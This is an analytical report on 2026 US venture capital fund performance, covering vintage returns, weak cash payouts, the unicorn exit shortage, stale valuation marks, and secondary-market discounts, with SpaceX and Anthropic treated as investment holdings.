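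The best funds are far ahead of the rest. In Carta's data, a 2017 fund needed a TVPI of 4.08 to be in the top tenth, more than twice the median. The top tenth of funds have an IRR above 20% a year for every starting year from 2017 to 2024 except 2021, while the threshold for the top quarter is never above 15.5%.

### Younger funds against older ones at the same age

A low DPI is normal in a young fund, because it spends its first years buying stakes and the companies then need time to grow. A fair comparison of 2021 and 2017 funds therefore has to be made at the same age, and the younger funds still look worse.

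Othman reports that the median 2019 fund has a DPI of 0.15, well behind 2017 and 2018 funds at the same age. Foley & Lardner's *What the Q2 2026 PitchBook data means for founders* (2026), which summarises PitchBook's longer record, reports that 2021 funds have returned almost no cash after five years, the worst result of any starting year this century. Most funds nearing the end of the usual ten-year life have not fully repaid their investors either. According to the NVCA, the median DPI is below 1 for every starting year of the past decade.

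Some payout figures are more encouraging. About 15% of 2023 funds had begun paying out after six quarters, a higher share than in any earlier group back to 2017. Crowdfund Insider's *Portion of New VC funds with $100M+ in Commitments Holds Steady* (2026), also using Carta's data, reports that 42% of 2020 funds had paid out something, up from 28% a year earlier. But these figures count a fund once it makes any payment, however small, so they are a poor measure of how much money investors received.

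The 2021 funds started buying when startups were most expensive. AngelList's researchers had warned that 2021 might be the first starting year since 2000 in which the typical fund lost money. The median has since risen to 1.12, but a 12% gain over five years is only about 2.3% a year if investors paid everything at the start, and somewhat more if they paid in stages. Neville (2026), in *You asked for MOIC. Here is Carta's latest data*, gives a slightly higher median of 1.24 for 2021 funds, measured against the money invested in companies, with a quarter of the funds at 1.00 or below.

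PitchBook reports weaker performance for the newest funds than AngelList does. The median fund is below break-even while the top tenth show very large paper gains, and the gap between them is the widest since the dot-com era. A TVPI below 1 isn't alarming by itself at this stage, because a fund pays management fees from its first year, before its companies have had time to raise again at higher prices.

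### A good year for returns and a poor one for payouts

Cambridge Associates' index of US venture funds returned 21.1% in 2025, ahead of listed shares and well ahead of private equity at 8.7% (Sample, Carneal and Slotsky, 2026, *US Private Equity & Venture Capital Benchmark Commentary*). PitchBook reports a one-year venture return of 17.1%, but only 5.7% a year over three years and 8% over five. Such an index pools all the funds, so a few large funds with stakes in the most successful AI companies can raise its return while the median fund's return barely changes.

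Cash payouts lagged, at between 11.7% and 12.8% of funds' asset value over the year, compared with a long-run average of 18.7%. At 12% a year, funds would need more than eight years to pay out what they own now if the prices of their holdings didn't change, compared with a little over five years at the long-run rate.

US venture funds held unsold investments valued at about $1.02 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the NVCA, which attributes the rise to mark-ups of AI companies. The difference between the old payout rate and the current one, applied to that sum, is $60 billion to $70 billion a year, about as much as all US venture funds raised from limited partners in 2025.

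Limited partners have been sending venture funds more than they get back. PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* puts their net cash flow since 2022 at minus $169 billion. Both mark-ups and new contributions raised fund asset values, which PitchBook reports grew 21.6% last year. If returns added 17.1% and payouts took away about 12%, limited partners must have put in new money equal to 16% or 17% of asset value, assuming that all the figures cover the same twelve months.

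### Unicorns and the shortage of exits

According to the NVCA, the United States had 992 unicorns with a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion at the end of September 2026, and 18 venture-backed companies had gone public in the previous three months. OpenAI and Anthropic, at their spring valuations, accounted for $1.8 trillion of the combined valuation, or nearly a third. The other 990 were worth an average of $3.9 billion. Anthropic's listing in November has since removed almost $1 trillion from the total.

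Exit totals look much healthier than the number of listings. US venture-backed exits came to $2.19 trillion in the first half of 2026, against $284 billion in all of 2025 and $865 billion in the record year of 2021. But SpaceX's listing and its all-share purchase of xAI made up roughly $1.95 trillion of the 2026 total. The remaining $230 billion or so is a decent half-year by recent standards. The NVCA report claims that SpaceX's listing generated more value than all exits of the past decade combined, but its own figures contradict this, since exits from 2016 to 2025 add up to $2.6 trillion and the listing was worth $1.7 trillion. The comparison may cover listings only.

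PitchBook also runs a statistical model that predicts how many companies will go public. Its predictions were good until 2021 but have been far too high since.

| Year | Predicted listing rate | Actual listing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| 2019 | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| 2020 | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| 2021 | 27.5% | 32.3% |
| 2022 | 26.2% | 10.3% |
| 2023 | 12.7% | 7.0% |
| 2024 | 19.4% | 6.8% |
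| 2025 | 20.1% | 8.5% |

From 2022 to 2025 the model predicted an average rate of about 20%, but the actual rate was about 8%. The analysts' forecasts for 2025 were closer. PitchBook's *US VC-Backed IPO Expectations* (2025) forecast 51 to 61 listings if interest rates fell and the economy stayed strong, and there were 49. In June the model gave 12 of 15 large private companies, including Databricks and Waymo, less than a 15% chance of listing within a year. Because its recent predictions have been too high, these may be too.

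The NVCA's yearbook estimates that only 5% of the 859 unicorns are ready to list, meaning that they have at least $300 million of revenue and a growth rate and profit margin that add up to 40% or more. That is 43 companies, less than one year's worth of listings at the 2025 pace of 49. The yearbook also divides all 859 unicorns by 49 listings a year to get 17.5 years, but this treats every unicorn as waiting to list. PitchBook's *Market Insights* page summarises an autumn 2026 analyst note that calls the backlog largely a myth, because many of these companies keep raising private money and stay private. This is worse for limited partners than a backlog would be, because a backlog would eventually clear as companies listed.

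### When a mark is an old price

According to the NVCA, 41% of US unicorns last raised money in 2022 or earlier. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (2026) reports that 844 unicorns worldwide, or 51.2%, had gone more than two years without a funding round. PitchBook has no valuation estimate of its own for 1,051 companies, nearly two-thirds of the total. Their latest published deals are 4.3 years old on average, so the typical price dates from about the end of 2021.

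When a company goes four years without a funding round, it is probably more often avoiding a lower price than doing well enough to need no money. Even under the fair-value rules, a fund can easily defend a modest discount from the old price to its auditor if there has been no new sale and the company shares little information. Resale buyers on Forge typically pay less than half of a company's 2021 price.

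PitchBook has tried to replace the old prices with estimates based on headcount, private competitors that have raised money and listed companies in the same business. Axios' *VC-backed unicorns are losing their horns* (2026) reports that many companies fall below $1 billion by this method, and that most of those had not raised in years. The total value of all unicorns hardly changed, at $4.4 trillion instead of $4.7 trillion, because the ten most valuable now account for about 52% of it, up from 18.5% in 2022. Old prices therefore barely distort the industry's total, but they are a large problem for a fund that owns none of those ten companies.

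When one of these companies is sold, liquidation preferences, which let investors get their money back first, can take much of the price. The median company that exits for more than $500 million has raised $323.7 million beforehand, about twice as much as ten years ago. If it sells for $550 million and all its investors ask for their money back, they take 59% and the other shareholders split the remaining $226 million. A fund that bought its stake early at a low price, but values it at the price of the last round, would receive much less than that value.

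### Averages that leave out the companies that didn't raise

Reports on rising startup prices usually measure the step-up in valuation between funding rounds, which leaves out companies that haven't raised again. The median step-up this year is 2.2 times for AI companies and 1.6 times for others, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

Suppose 100 startups were each valued at $100 million. Forty raise again at $160 million. The other sixty can't raise, and a buyer would pay $50 million for each. The reported step-up is 1.6 times because it counts only the forty that raised. Together, the hundred companies are worth $9.4 billion, 6% less than before. But a fund that owned an equal stake in each and kept the old price for the sixty would report a 24% gain.

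The databases can have the same bias, especially at the earliest stage. Othman (2025), in *Are Consensus Seed Rounds Better*, disputes a PitchBook finding that the most expensive seed rounds did better than the rest. He argues that PitchBook often adds a startup's early rounds only once the company has become visible, so seed investments that failed unnoticed never enter the data. Othman works with AngelList, whose data compete with PitchBook's, but the problem isn't unique to PitchBook. Neumann, in *There is No Such Thing as Pre-Seed Valuation Data*, makes a similar complaint about historical valuation reports in general. No one counts how many seed-stage startups are still alive, so *Taking Stock of the Seed Stage* (2026) estimates the number with a model, which suggests that it is shrinking.

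Seed prices have another weakness as marks. *Seed Stage Valuations Don't Behave Like Real Valuations* (Walker, 2024) summarises the investor Nnamdi Iregbulem's argument that they aren't really valuations, because they follow from how much of the company each side expects to own. In 2025 the median seed round was $3.5 million and the median pre-money valuation $16 million, which gives the investors about 18%. If investors always want 18%, the same company on the same day would have a post-money valuation of $19.5 million if it raised $3.5 million and $39 million if it raised $7 million. A young fund whose companies have only raised seed money bases its reported performance on valuations set this way.

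### Marks while a manager is raising money

A manager who is about to ask limited partners for a new fund has a reason to report high valuations for the previous one. In 2026, most managers are in that position most of the time, because the median gap between funds has fallen to 1.7 years. The earlier fund can't have paid out much by then, so managers have to rely on paper values when they pitch the next one.

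Academic studies find that some managers do overstate the value of their funds. *How Fair Are the Valuations of Private Equity Funds?* (Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, 2013) uses the records of CalPERS, the Californian public employees' pension fund, to compare reported values with the cash that funds later paid. It finds that valuations were inflated while managers were raising their next fund, and that the excess gradually disappeared afterwards. *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay* (Chakraborty and Ewens, 2018) finds that venture firms wrote off more failed companies after closing a new fund, which means a manager can keep reported values high just by delaying write-offs.

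*Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?* (Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, 2019) found that underperforming managers were the ones who inflated returns, and that they were less likely to raise a next fund. On average, investors apparently saw through the inflation. Limited partners seem sceptical now too. Rick Zullo, who runs the early-stage firm Equal Ventures, says in an interview in the NVCA report that fundraising is extremely hard without some excitement around a manager, even with good paper returns and some cash paid out.

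### What a stake in a fund sells for

A limited partner who doesn't want to wait for a fund to return cash can sell its stake to another investor, who takes over any remaining payments owed to the fund. Buyers quote prices as a percentage of the fund's last reported value. The investment bank Jefferies, which arranges such sales, put the average price for venture stakes at about 75% of reported value in 2024.

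At that price, an investor in the median 2021 fund, which has a TVPI of 1.12 and has made no payouts, would get back 84 cents per dollar invested, a loss instead of a small paper gain. An investor in Carta's median 2017 fund would end with about 1.5 times its money instead of 1.89 times, counting the cash already received.

A 25% discount doesn't mean that the marks are 25% too high, because the buyer wants a profit for waiting years and the reported value is usually a few months old by the time of the sale. Sellers may also be parting with their weaker funds. But a pension fund that needs cash still has to accept the discount.

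The estimates of around $100 billion a year for the secondary market cover sales of shares in individual startups, so they are little help in judging what a stake in an ordinary fund would sell for.

### Who shares in the largest exits

Neither PitchBook nor the NVCA gives a number for the funds that own shares in SpaceX or Anthropic. The NVCA report forecasts that a large portion of venture investors, and of their limited partners, will receive nothing from these listings or from OpenAI's. Much of the money isn't going to venture funds, because Musk, Amazon and Google hold such large stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

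Those who do own shares can do very well. PitchBook reported that the University of North Carolina's investment fund returned 37.8% in its last financial year, largely because of a SpaceX stake that began with a $2 million cheque. Anthropic probably matters more to funds that started after 2020, because they were investing during its early rounds. A $100 million fund that put $2 million into Anthropic's May 2023 round and kept every share would have a stake worth $148 million at the $83 offer price, which adds about 1.5 to the fund's TVPI. Even if the other 98% of its money had only kept its value, the fund would be among the best of its year.

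The latest benchmarks don't include most of the cash from SpaceX. Carta's figures stop at the end of March 2026 and AngelList's at the start of July, while the first large release of SpaceX shares came on 6 August. The next benchmarks should show higher payouts for the funds that own SpaceX, and perhaps a much better average. The median can't rise much if most funds don't own any SpaceX shares.

### How much of this is normal

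Defenders of venture marks have a good case that marks are often too low. Jenkinson and his co-authors found that, outside fundraising periods, reported values were conservative and fell about 35% short of what funds later paid out. Brown and his co-authors concluded that the best funds probably understate their holdings, perhaps to keep gains in reserve for a bad quarter. All four large AI companies that have listed since 2025 sold shares to the public at or above their last private price.

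Unicorns as a group have a much worse record. According to the NVCA yearbook, 67% of the unicorns that listed in 2025 did so below their last private valuation. Both findings can be true if marks are too high for most companies and too low for the few that become very large. The total dollar value of the marks could then be about right, or even too low, while the typical fund's marks were too high.

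Venture returns have always come from a handful of companies, which is the other defence offered for the weak median. That explains the spread between funds, but not why 2021 funds have paid out less after five years than any others this century, or why the payout rate is a third below its long-run average. A few winners also earned most of the money in the earlier periods. SpaceX and Anthropic may yet bring the average payout back to normal. An endowment with stakes in dozens of the best-connected funds would receive about that average or better, while a small pension fund that backed three ordinary managers in 2021 would be more likely to get the median.
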